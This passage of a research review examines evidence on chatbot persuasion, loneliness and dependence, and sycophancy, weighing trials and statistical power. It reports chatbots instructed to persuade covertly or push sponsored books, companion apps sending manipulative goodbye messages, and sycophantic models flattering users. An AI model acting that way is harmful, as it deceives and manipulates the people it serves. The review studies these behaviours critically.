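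Velez and colleagues argue that companies also have a commercial reason to avoid hidden persuasion. People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. This is weak evidence that users would leave, since the group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent it about as many messages. However, participants were paid, which gave them a reason to stay.

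A better safeguard may be that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could send it the same questions every week and look for changes without needing a company's data. This would work well if the chatbot pushed everyone in the same direction, but it would be harder if the chatbot adapted its arguments to each user's opinions, as it did in this experiment, because the auditors would have to pose as people with different views.

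### Getting people to act

The field experiment measured opinions, but a campaign may care more about getting people who already agree with it to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report experiments with 14,779 British adults in April 2026. They tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with conversations about a neutral subject, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

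The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few combinations, these figures are also compatible with a fairly strong relationship. Better evidence is that the instruction to provide information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The chatbot also changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did.

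A chatbot that barely changes anyone's mind might therefore still get a cause's supporters to act. If a passing appeal to sign a petition lost about nine-tenths of its effect in ordinary use, as the arguments about UBI did, it would still raise signing by one or two percentage points. By comparison, Facebook's voting notice in 2010 raised turnout by 0.39 points. But voting takes more effort than signing a petition, and nobody has run a field experiment to test this, so the calculation is only a reason to run one. Participants in the petition experiments, like those in the earlier ones, were also paid to talk to the chatbot, so the results don't show how often people would have such conversations otherwise.

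### When users ask for advice

Exposure is much less of an obstacle when people raise the subject themselves, such as when they ask a chatbot what to buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. Participants could keep the book or exchange it for $1. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Among participants who used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote them.

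Warning participants and labelling the sponsored books made little difference, and 55.5% still chose one. Telling the chatbot to hide what it was doing reduced the figure to 40.7%, so secrecy made persuasion less effective here too. That was still nearly twice the figure for the search page, and only 14.6% of those participants reported noticing any bias. Most people who had decided to keep their book still kept it after the researchers explained the experiment.

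Hidden persuasion probably worked better in the book study than in the UBI experiment because participants wanted a recommendation, had no strong preference among unfamiliar books and chose straight away. The study was still a paid survey, and it is easy to talk someone into a cheap book. But people already commonly ask chatbots to help them choose products, as participants did in the study, so the result is likely to apply to real shopping better than the results of paid conversations about politics apply to real elections.

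People rarely ask chatbots how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation. At the 0.5% rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss the election less than once in two months, on average. People who ask for a recommendation may be few, but they want the chatbot's opinion, so an experiment in which a chatbot mentions a policy in passing is a poor guide to how they would respond.

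## Does chatbot use make people lonelier or more dependent?

A persuasion experiment can measure the effect of a single conversation, but loneliness and emotional dependence (distress at being without a chatbot, or a felt need for it) are thought to develop over months of regular use, which researchers can't easily assign. The best-known attempt is a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Some journalists cited it to report that ChatGPT might make people lonelier and others that it might make them less lonely, but neither claim was based on a comparison the researchers had randomised.

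### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Four of the eleven researchers worked for OpenAI. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (open-ended, personal or non-personal), which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use" of it.

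The researchers set the same five-minute minimum for everyone, and participants chose whether to go beyond it.

The March 2025 version emphasised two results. Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among people who used them a lot, especially with the neutral voice. In every group, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, keeps only the second result and reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions.

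Both summaries can accurately describe the same data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that voice reduces loneliness by 0.06 SD among the half of participants who chat least and increases it by 0.04 SD among the other half. The average effect is then a reduction of 0.01 SD, too small for a trial of this size to detect. One summary could describe the pattern within the trial's assigned groups, while the other reports that the groups did not differ on average.

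The pattern within the groups is less reliable, because participants chose how much to chat after being assigned voice or text. Perhaps all sorts of people will chat for an hour with a pleasant voice, but only unusually lonely people will type for an hour. Heavy voice users and heavy text users would then be different kinds of people, even though the original groups were alike.

The revised null result is weak evidence of no effect. With about 327 people in each of the three voice and text groups, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 SD. If loneliness at the start and end correlated at 0.8, adjusting for the starting scores would lower the detectable difference to about 0.13 SD. The trial could therefore easily have missed an effect of 0.1 SD. It also compared kinds of chatbot with one another, so even a precise null result would not have shown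 that chatbots in general are harmless.

The remaining result, on heavy use, is a correlation and has the same weakness as the HomeNet findings. People who became lonely during the month may have talked to ChatGPT more because they were lonely. The associations were also small, with coefficients no larger than 0.06, as Guingrich and Graziano (2025) note in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*.

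### Opposite headlines

Averaged over all nine groups, participants became slightly less lonely during the month and spent slightly less time with other people. It is unclear whether ChatGPT contributed to either change, because every participant used it. The season might have affected people's social lives, and some participants may have joined during a difficult period and then recovered, as people usually do. A comparison with a group that used no chatbot during the same month would have shown the chatbot's effect.

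Fortune's headline, *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*, presented a correlation with heavy use as a possible effect of ChatGPT, though in the article Nolan (2025) mostly used more careful words such as "linked" and "correlated". DeepLearning.AI's *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* did the same with the change over the month, saying that ChatGPT "may ease loneliness but increase dependence", though it later mentioned the missing control group.

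Nolan also reported that personal conversations were correlated with more loneliness. The researchers had assigned the topics at random, so this finding could have been causal. But personal conversation was one of the experimental conditions, and the revised abstract reports no significant effects for those conditions.

### Trials with a comparison group

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

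This null result is weaker than the one from MIT and OpenAI. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 SD or larger. The trial did show that people's own accounts of a chatbot's effects can be unreliable. Participants who thought of Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but they did not score differently on the social health questionnaire.

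In a third trial, a team at the University of British Columbia asked 296 first-semester students to text another student every day for two weeks, chat with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or write a one-sentence diary entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and Sam was no better than the diary. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a person and 2% in each of the other groups, according to extracts from a 404 Media article in Cabinets of Wisdom's *Texting a random stranger better for loneliness than talking to a chatbot*.

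The human partners had advantages that Sam lacked. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that they had briefly met the participants in person. They could also become real friends, and a third of the students in that group exchanged contact details. The result is good evidence that a new student should text a classmate rather than a chatbot if a classmate is available, but, as the researchers stressed, it doesn't show that the chatbot did harm.

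Other experiments have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, reviews several, including his own, in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger and more than watching YouTube. These results need not conflict with the Canadian ones, because a chatbot could make someone feel better after each conversation without making them less lonely in general. De Freitas's experiments measured how lonely people felt at the time, and the relief did not build up over a week of daily use. The Canadian students also felt less negative after chatting with Sam, but their general loneliness had not changed two weeks later.

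De Freitas also describes a six-week trial in which students given a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students given nothing. The trial ran longer than the others and had a control group, but people who receive a wellness app may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. An app designed to improve wellbeing is also a poor guide to the effects of one designed to keep people talking.

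Pooling the trials doesn't yet help much. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three trials with 190 participants in total. It reports no significant effect on loneliness, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 2.57 standard deviations to an increase of 1.23, which is too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction.

### Taking ChatGPT away

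Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tried the approach that economists had used with Facebook and paid people to stop using AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned 306 to stop for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Robert Kraut, who had led the HomeNet study almost 30 years earlier, was on the team.

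Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often, and the time they spent working did not measurably change. Emotional state and broader wellbeing did not differ significantly between the groups. Among the 442 people who answered another survey two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

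Few participants used ChatGPT as a companion, and 84% used it most often for some kind of productivity. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people who lose their AI assistant turn to other people for help, and some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. But only 7.7% of the comments about social life mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42% reported little or no change.

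This is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use makes people lonelier, but it is not strong. The main effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who could earn a much larger bonus. The researchers also changed their main statistical model after registering the study, although an analysis that was closer to the original plan and adjusted for the dropouts gave estimates of similar size.

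The experiment also partly tests the claim that heavy use causes loneliness. If each extra hour does harm, the heaviest users should gain most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues did not find that heavier daily users gained more, although people who had had an account for longer did. Daily use was self-reported, and such reports are often inaccurate, which could have hidden a real pattern. Still, the result doesn't support a causal reading of the MIT and OpenAI correlation.

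As with Facebook, experiments that pay individuals to stop using chatbots can't measure how their use affects other people. If people use ChatGPT instead of asking their friends for advice, the friends lose those conversations too, even if they never use AI themselves.

### Does the loneliness come first?

Trials have lasted weeks, so evidence on longer periods comes from surveys that follow people who choose their own level of use. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants had recently used chatbots socially, such as for conversation or advice on life decisions (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

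Folk and Dunn got different results depending on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, isolation predicted more chatbot use four months later, and more chatbot use predicted more isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The evidence is therefore stronger that lonely people turn to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonelier. The broader measure is more stable, so it may be slow to show a real harm, or the result from the single question may be a fluke.

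Folk and Dunn called their analyses exploratory and urged caution, but The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) said in its headline that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier". Universities also publish headlines that go further than the research. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reported on an observational study in which people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing. Their wellbeing might well have been low before they started using companions.

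Some of the same Stanford researchers then followed users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users at the start and 439 of them again at the end. The subtitle states that sustained companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing through less contact with people. But how intensively people used chatbots at the start had no significant direct association with their wellbeing a year later. The reported association is indirect, and comes from multiplying two links:

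indirect association = (early use → later use) × (later use → later wellbeing)

The first link is strong, since heavy users tend to remain heavy users. The second is weak, and the product of the two is only −0.02 to −0.03. For the second link, use, wellbeing and contact with other people were all measured in the same survey, so the study can't show which changed first. An unhappy person who stopped seeing friends and then talked more to Character.AI would produce the same numbers. 63% of the original participants did not return, so the results could differ for those who left.

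### What counts as dependence?

Researchers at least agree roughly on how to measure loneliness, for which most use versions of the same questionnaire. They have no such agreement on dependence. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, use three ideas often applied to addiction, alongside attachment:

- salience, when the activity dominates someone's thoughts and behaviour
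- tolerance, when they need more of it to get the same effect
- withdrawal, when they feel bad after stopping or cutting down.

Other teams ask how sad people feel when a conversation ends, or whether they act on the chatbot's advice. These measures can produce different results. In a five-week trial that Guingrich and Graziano describe, people who were asked to confide in a chatbot every day became more attached to it but not more dependent on it.

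A high score is also hard to interpret, because most people would be sad to lose a friend or a dog, and that isn't considered a disorder. Replika users told De Freitas and his colleagues that they would mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. De Freitas thinks such attachments can be good for people, and objects mainly to apps that exploit them. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all five used manipulative messages, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?", when users tried to say goodbye.

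A comparison group without a chatbot would have helped a lot in studying loneliness, but it is little use for studying dependence, because people can't miss a chatbot they never had. Researchers can instead randomise how the chatbot behaves. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal for some participants, and colder and more formal for others.

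The warmer versions raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 and the intention to seek AI companionship in future by nearly 6 points. These are causal effects on attachment, which the MIT and OpenAI trial did not establish. The warmer versions had no measurable effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection, and the plausible range excludes a change of more than about 0.1 standard deviations. This estimate is much more precise than those from the other trials, but it only compares warm chatbots with cold ones, and both could make people lonelier than having no chatbot.

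Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of "dependency formation", because over the month they came to like the AI less but became sadder when conversations ended. The method sorts people into four categories according to whether each of these two trends went up or down, so random fluctuations alone would put about a quarter of them in each. The 23% therefore does not show what share of users become dependent. Comparing the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, about one more fitted the pattern.

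People's behavior may reveal more about dependence than their self-reports. A month after the Replika trial, 22% of the chatbot group had continued using Replika, while 62% of the other group had continued playing word games. By that measure, the chatbot was less habit-forming than the games, at least for people who had not sought it out. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in emotional state when regular ChatGPT users stopped using it for two weeks, which suggests that severe withdrawal is not typical. But they recruited only people willing to stop for $40 a week, and anyone badly dependent on ChatGPT would probably have refused.

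### Rare and severe harm

Families have sued AI companies after the deaths of young users, and Hwang and colleagues cite cases of self-harm and suicide connected with AI companions. The trials provide no evidence against the possibility that chatbots contributed to these deaths. If regular use caused a severe crisis in, hypothetically, one person in 10,000, a trial with 981 participants would have about a nine in ten chance of including no such person, and one case would barely change the average. Among 800 million users, the same risk would mean 80,000 crises.

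A larger trial would be impractical. If such crises already happened to one person in 10,000 and chatbots doubled the rate, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. They would also have to enrol people at high risk, whom ethics committees want them to protect. Kirk and colleagues rightly monitored their participants' welfare throughout, but this made the trial safer than ordinary use.

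The cases are hard to interpret because, among hundreds of millions of users, many will die by suicide each year for reasons unrelated to AI, and some of them will have talked to a chatbot beforehand. Rare benefits are just as easy to miss. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped to prevent them from killing themselves. This evidence is also testimony, and the users can't know what they would have done without the app.

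Transcripts can provide better evidence in a single case, because they show whether the chatbot encouraged someone or directed them to help. Researchers can also test products directly, and audits have found that companion apps often respond badly to messages about self-harm. A company can fix that without knowing the average effect on loneliness. To learn how often chatbots cause such crises, researchers could compare the chat histories of people treated in hospital for self-harm with those of similar people who were not. They would need the patients' consent and probably the companies' help, and they would have to work out whether the conversations made the crisis worse or started because of it.

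## What has been shown about the effects of sycophantic AI on people?

Researchers can measure sycophancy by sending a chatbot questions and reading its replies, whereas they can study loneliness and dependence only by studying users. Showing that sycophancy harms anyone still takes experiments on people. There is good evidence that chatbots are sycophantic, but much less that the sycophancy of ordinary chatbots does harm, because the best-known experiments compared a flattering chatbot with one instructed to condemn the user.

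### How much more do models approve than people?

The main study of both questions is Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which appeared in *Science* in March 2026. The team gave 11 models three sets of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each of which a person had already answered.
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team chose only posts whose authors the forum had blamed.
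- 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, irresponsible or dishonest, such as faking a supervisor's signature.

For the advice requests and the harmful statements, the team used GPT-4o to sort the replies, and then calculated:

endorsement rate = replies that affirm the user's action ÷ (replies that affirm it + replies that reject it)

Cheng and colleagues' main result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% seems to be a gap in percentage points, because they label each model in their chart with its difference from the human rate, which was 39% on the advice requests. That would put the models' average near 88%, more than twice the human rate. If the 49% were a relative increase, the average would be about 58%.

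The rate covers only replies that took a clear side. Human checkers could not reliably separate neutral replies from those that merely implied approval, so the team excluded both. For a typical model, 885 of the 3,027 replies to advice requests remained, or 29%, so the rate does not mean that chatbots explicitly approve of what users have done in nine conversations out of ten. Cheng and colleagues still found models much more approving than people when they counted in other ways.

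The forum result is weaker evidence of sycophancy than it seems. Models cleared the poster in 51% of posts and humans in 0%, but the human figure is zero only because the team selected posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so a coin toss would have cleared 50%. Distinguishing sycophancy from poor judgement would also require knowing how often the same models blamed posters whom the forum had cleared. Another option is to describe the same quarrel from each side and count how often a model clears both parties, as *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* does (Naveed and Fain, 2026). A model that often clears both is probably siding with whoever is asking.

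### Are strangers on Reddit a fair comparison?

The human advice came from top-voted Reddit answers and professional columnists. The writers had never met the person asking and risked nothing by being blunt. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July 2026 letter to *Science*, Meng questioned the study's methods and interpretation, arguing that such baselines may not reflect real social life, in which "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

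In a reply published with the letter, Cheng and colleagues wrote that the right baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play, and that any single baseline is imperfect. They had chosen outsiders with no stake in the quarrel because many users regard AI as a neutral source. They got similar results with paid online workers as the judges. They said they did not know whether close friends would be more or less approving than strangers.

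The baseline is fair for someone who asks a chatbot for an impartial opinion. But if chatbots are replacing friends, the important question is whether they flatter people more than friends do, and the baseline doesn't measure that. Researchers could test this by asking people's friends to respond to the same dilemmas.

### Which version of the model?

Cheng and colleagues tested the models between March and August 2025. Four were commercial: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The other seven, from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, have downloadable weights, so people can keep running them indefinitely. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), six weeks before the paper came out. By then only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day, though developers could still build it into their own products.

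A model can also change without changing its name. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company adjusted the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. A week-long experiment on ChatGPT that started on 23 April would have given its participants the old model, the new one, the new one with corrected instructions, and then the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o. (Cheng and colleagues used a version from November 2024, so their results do not include this episode.)

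In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed the model's sycophancy on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company hadn't tested specifically for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. This account supports Cheng and colleagues' argument that training models to please users can make them sycophantic. They also argue that companies have little incentive to fix the problem, but the withdrawal within days is some evidence against that, at least for extreme cases.

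More recent measurements still find sycophancy, but the rate varies widely with the subject and the test. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test that continued conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Choosing conversations this way favours a new model if different conversations make it sycophantic. Anthropic was also grading its own product with another of its models.

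Naveed and Fain found that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark when given no special instructions, and 54.8% of the time when told to put accuracy first. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, its accuracy was 59.6% without the accuracy instructions and 81.9% with them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made the widest comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. These percentages cannot be compared with one another or with the 49%, because each team counted something different.

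### Three experiments on 2,405 people

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments on how sycophantic AI affects users. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four forum posts whose writers the forum had blamed. They then read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

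Afterwards, participants rated how far they thought they were in the right, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change something about themselves. The table shows the difference between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic groups in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
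| Imagined conflict, reply from "human" or "AI" | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the supposed source of the reply measurably changed these effects. The live chat was the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects. Judging by the width of the plausible ranges, its effects were roughly 0.6 standard deviations for people's belief that they were right and 0.25 for their willingness to make amends, which is large for a single conversation.

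In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in an imagined conflict, 75% of the non-sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the sycophantic group. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but nobody received the letters.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had posted a preprint with the same title in October, reporting two experiments on 1,604 people. The *Science* version added the experiment on whether the reply came from a human or an AI. It reused some of the earlier dilemmas and replies and found somewhat smaller effects, so it partly replicates the other imagined-conflict experiment. The live-chat result still comes only from the original 800 people.

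Cheng and colleagues measured the "dependence" in their title by asking participants to rate how much they trusted the chatbot and how likely they were to use it again for similar questions. Dependence questionnaires instead measure distress or felt need. Willingness to return was 13% higher in the sycophantic group, or 0.61 points in the live chat. The researchers did not observe whether anyone came back.

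### Flattery or condemnation?

According to the preprint, the sycophantic chatbot in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other chatbot was instructed to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore estimated the difference between being told you were right and being told you were wrong. If people who had talked to nobody would have rated themselves 5.2 for being in the right, about the same as the sycophantic group, then flattery would have had no effect, and the whole difference would have come from the disapproving chatbot lowering the other group's ratings.

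Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as approval. That is a reasonable explanation, but a group that talked about something else would have avoided the problem. The design also makes the preference for the sycophantic chatbot unsurprising, since the alternative had just called people's behaviour morally unacceptable.

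It is also unclear whether people who talked to the sycophantic AI in the live chat judged their conflicts less accurately. The researchers had asked for ambiguous disputes, and nobody knew who was at fault, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may not have been at fault. The imagined conflicts did at least come with an independent verdict that the user was wrong.

Researchers have since run one test with a neutral comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports it in a footnote, as an extra preregistered experiment with 1,099 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other party more or consider that person's perspective less. If the two groups were equal in size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.17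 SD. The result doesn't refute the *Science* paper, which measured different outcomes. But it counts against a suggestion by Cheng, who worked on both studies, that sycophantic AI does harm by drawing attention away from the other person's perspective.

### What do ordinary chatbots do?

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare with 3,285 people, including a control group that talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. Chatbots instructed to validate participants' views made those views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots instructed to challenge them had the opposite effect. The validating chatbots also raised people's opinions of their own intelligence and empathy.

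The third experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. One-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A company that removed the validation but kept the one-sided facts might therefore make its chatbot less enjoyable without making it less harmful.

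Two of the three experiments also tested a chatbot with no special instructions. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, these standard models had no effect on attitudes. But in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 105 people used a standard GPT model while trying to discover a hidden rule about numbers, and their confidence rose by 5.4 points over three rounds. This increase was small (0.24 SD), and some of it could be due to practice, since it compares the same people before and after.

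Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence on ordinary chatbots, and it suggests that sycophancy does not entrench people. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much money to share with a stranger and how the stock market would move. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to be more sycophantic. If sycophancy entrenches people, those who started on opposite sides should end up further apart.

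The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the two sides 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers more accurate where there was a correct one. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but still left them no further apart than deciding alone did.

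This result is compatible with harm from sycophancy. If the information in a conversation brought people together by 0.30 SD and the slant pushed them apart by 0.08 SD, consulting the chatbot would be better than deciding alone, but a less slanted chatbot would be better still. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the total effect of consulting a chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of changing whose side it takes. People also had little pride at stake in most of the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied. Someone who wants to hear that a divorce is all the other person's fault may be less open to the other side's arguments than someone dividing up an investment.

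Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between ordinary, sycophantic and accuracy-first chatbots in how often people changed their opinions, or in the quality of emails they wrote with the chatbot's feedback. But each experiment had only about 50 people per chatbot. A simple comparison of groups that small would reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more, although asking each person about several topics or emails makes it possible to detect somewhat smaller ones.

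People do not seem to want unlimited flattery. Naveed and Fain's participants found the accuracy-first chatbot less respectful and less satisfying, but did not rate the sycophantic chatbots above the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Companies therefore have a reason to keep chatbots from contradicting users, but less reason to make chatbots more flattering than they already are.

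### Can a warning help?

Some proposed laws would require chatbots to carry warnings. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with the sycophantic chatbot from the *Science* study. A label stating only that the chatbot was AI made no measurable difference. Labels warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust and perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 SD, but did not significantly reduce people's belief that they were right.

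The title overstates the contrast. The two sycophancy warnings reduced belief in being right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 SD, nearly as much as the 0.11 SD fall in perceived objectivity, and the plausible ranges extend to reductions of about 0.20 SD. The researchers had said in advance that they would conclude that there was no meaningful effect only if the range excluded a benefit of 0.15 SD, and for belief in being right it did not. The warnings did not remove an effect of 0.6 SD, but they may have reduced it a little.

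### Three weeks of advice

In their main experiment, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. By the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations.

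This is the best evidence so far of harm from repeated use, because it compares flattery with neutrality. However, the group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, while the others rated their social satisfaction during the study, so the experiment can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The team also chose topics on which flattery was likely to be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect in everyday use could be smaller.

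The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ measurably on several other outcomes, including time spent with other people, how well people felt others understood them, and intellectual humility. Three weeks may be too short for a change in satisfaction to affect how people treat their friends, or the change may never have that effect.

### From intentions to relationships

Research has not yet shown whether a change in someone's stated intentions after one conversation leads to changes in their relationships or decisions over months. Persuasion research gives reason for caution, because the chatbots that changed people's opinions most were not the best at getting them to act. A person who leaves a flattering conversation unwilling to apologise may still apologise the next morning. Someone who consults a chatbot after every argument may instead apologise a little less each time and eventually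 lose a friend. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts cannot show how people acted on Claude's advice.

Researchers could find out by recruiting people who are in a quarrel and randomly assigning them to use an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that presents both sides, or no chatbot. Months later, they could ask both parties to each quarrel whether anyone had apologised and whether they were still in touch. If 50% of the people without a chatbot apologised, and using an ordinary chatbot reduced that to 45%, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

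## How should early estimates be discounted, and when should they be acted on?

If the proposed experiment on quarrels had 200 people in each group instead of 1,600, researchers would usually miss a fall from 50% to 45% in the share who apologise. Any statistically significant difference they did find would be at least ten percentage points, twice the true one, because anything smaller would fail the test. Many early studies are also too small. Since journals and newspapers prefer significant results, the first published effects of a technology tend to be too large.

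### The exaggeration ratio

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give a way to measure this. They imagine repeating a study many times with the same design and looking only at the significant results:

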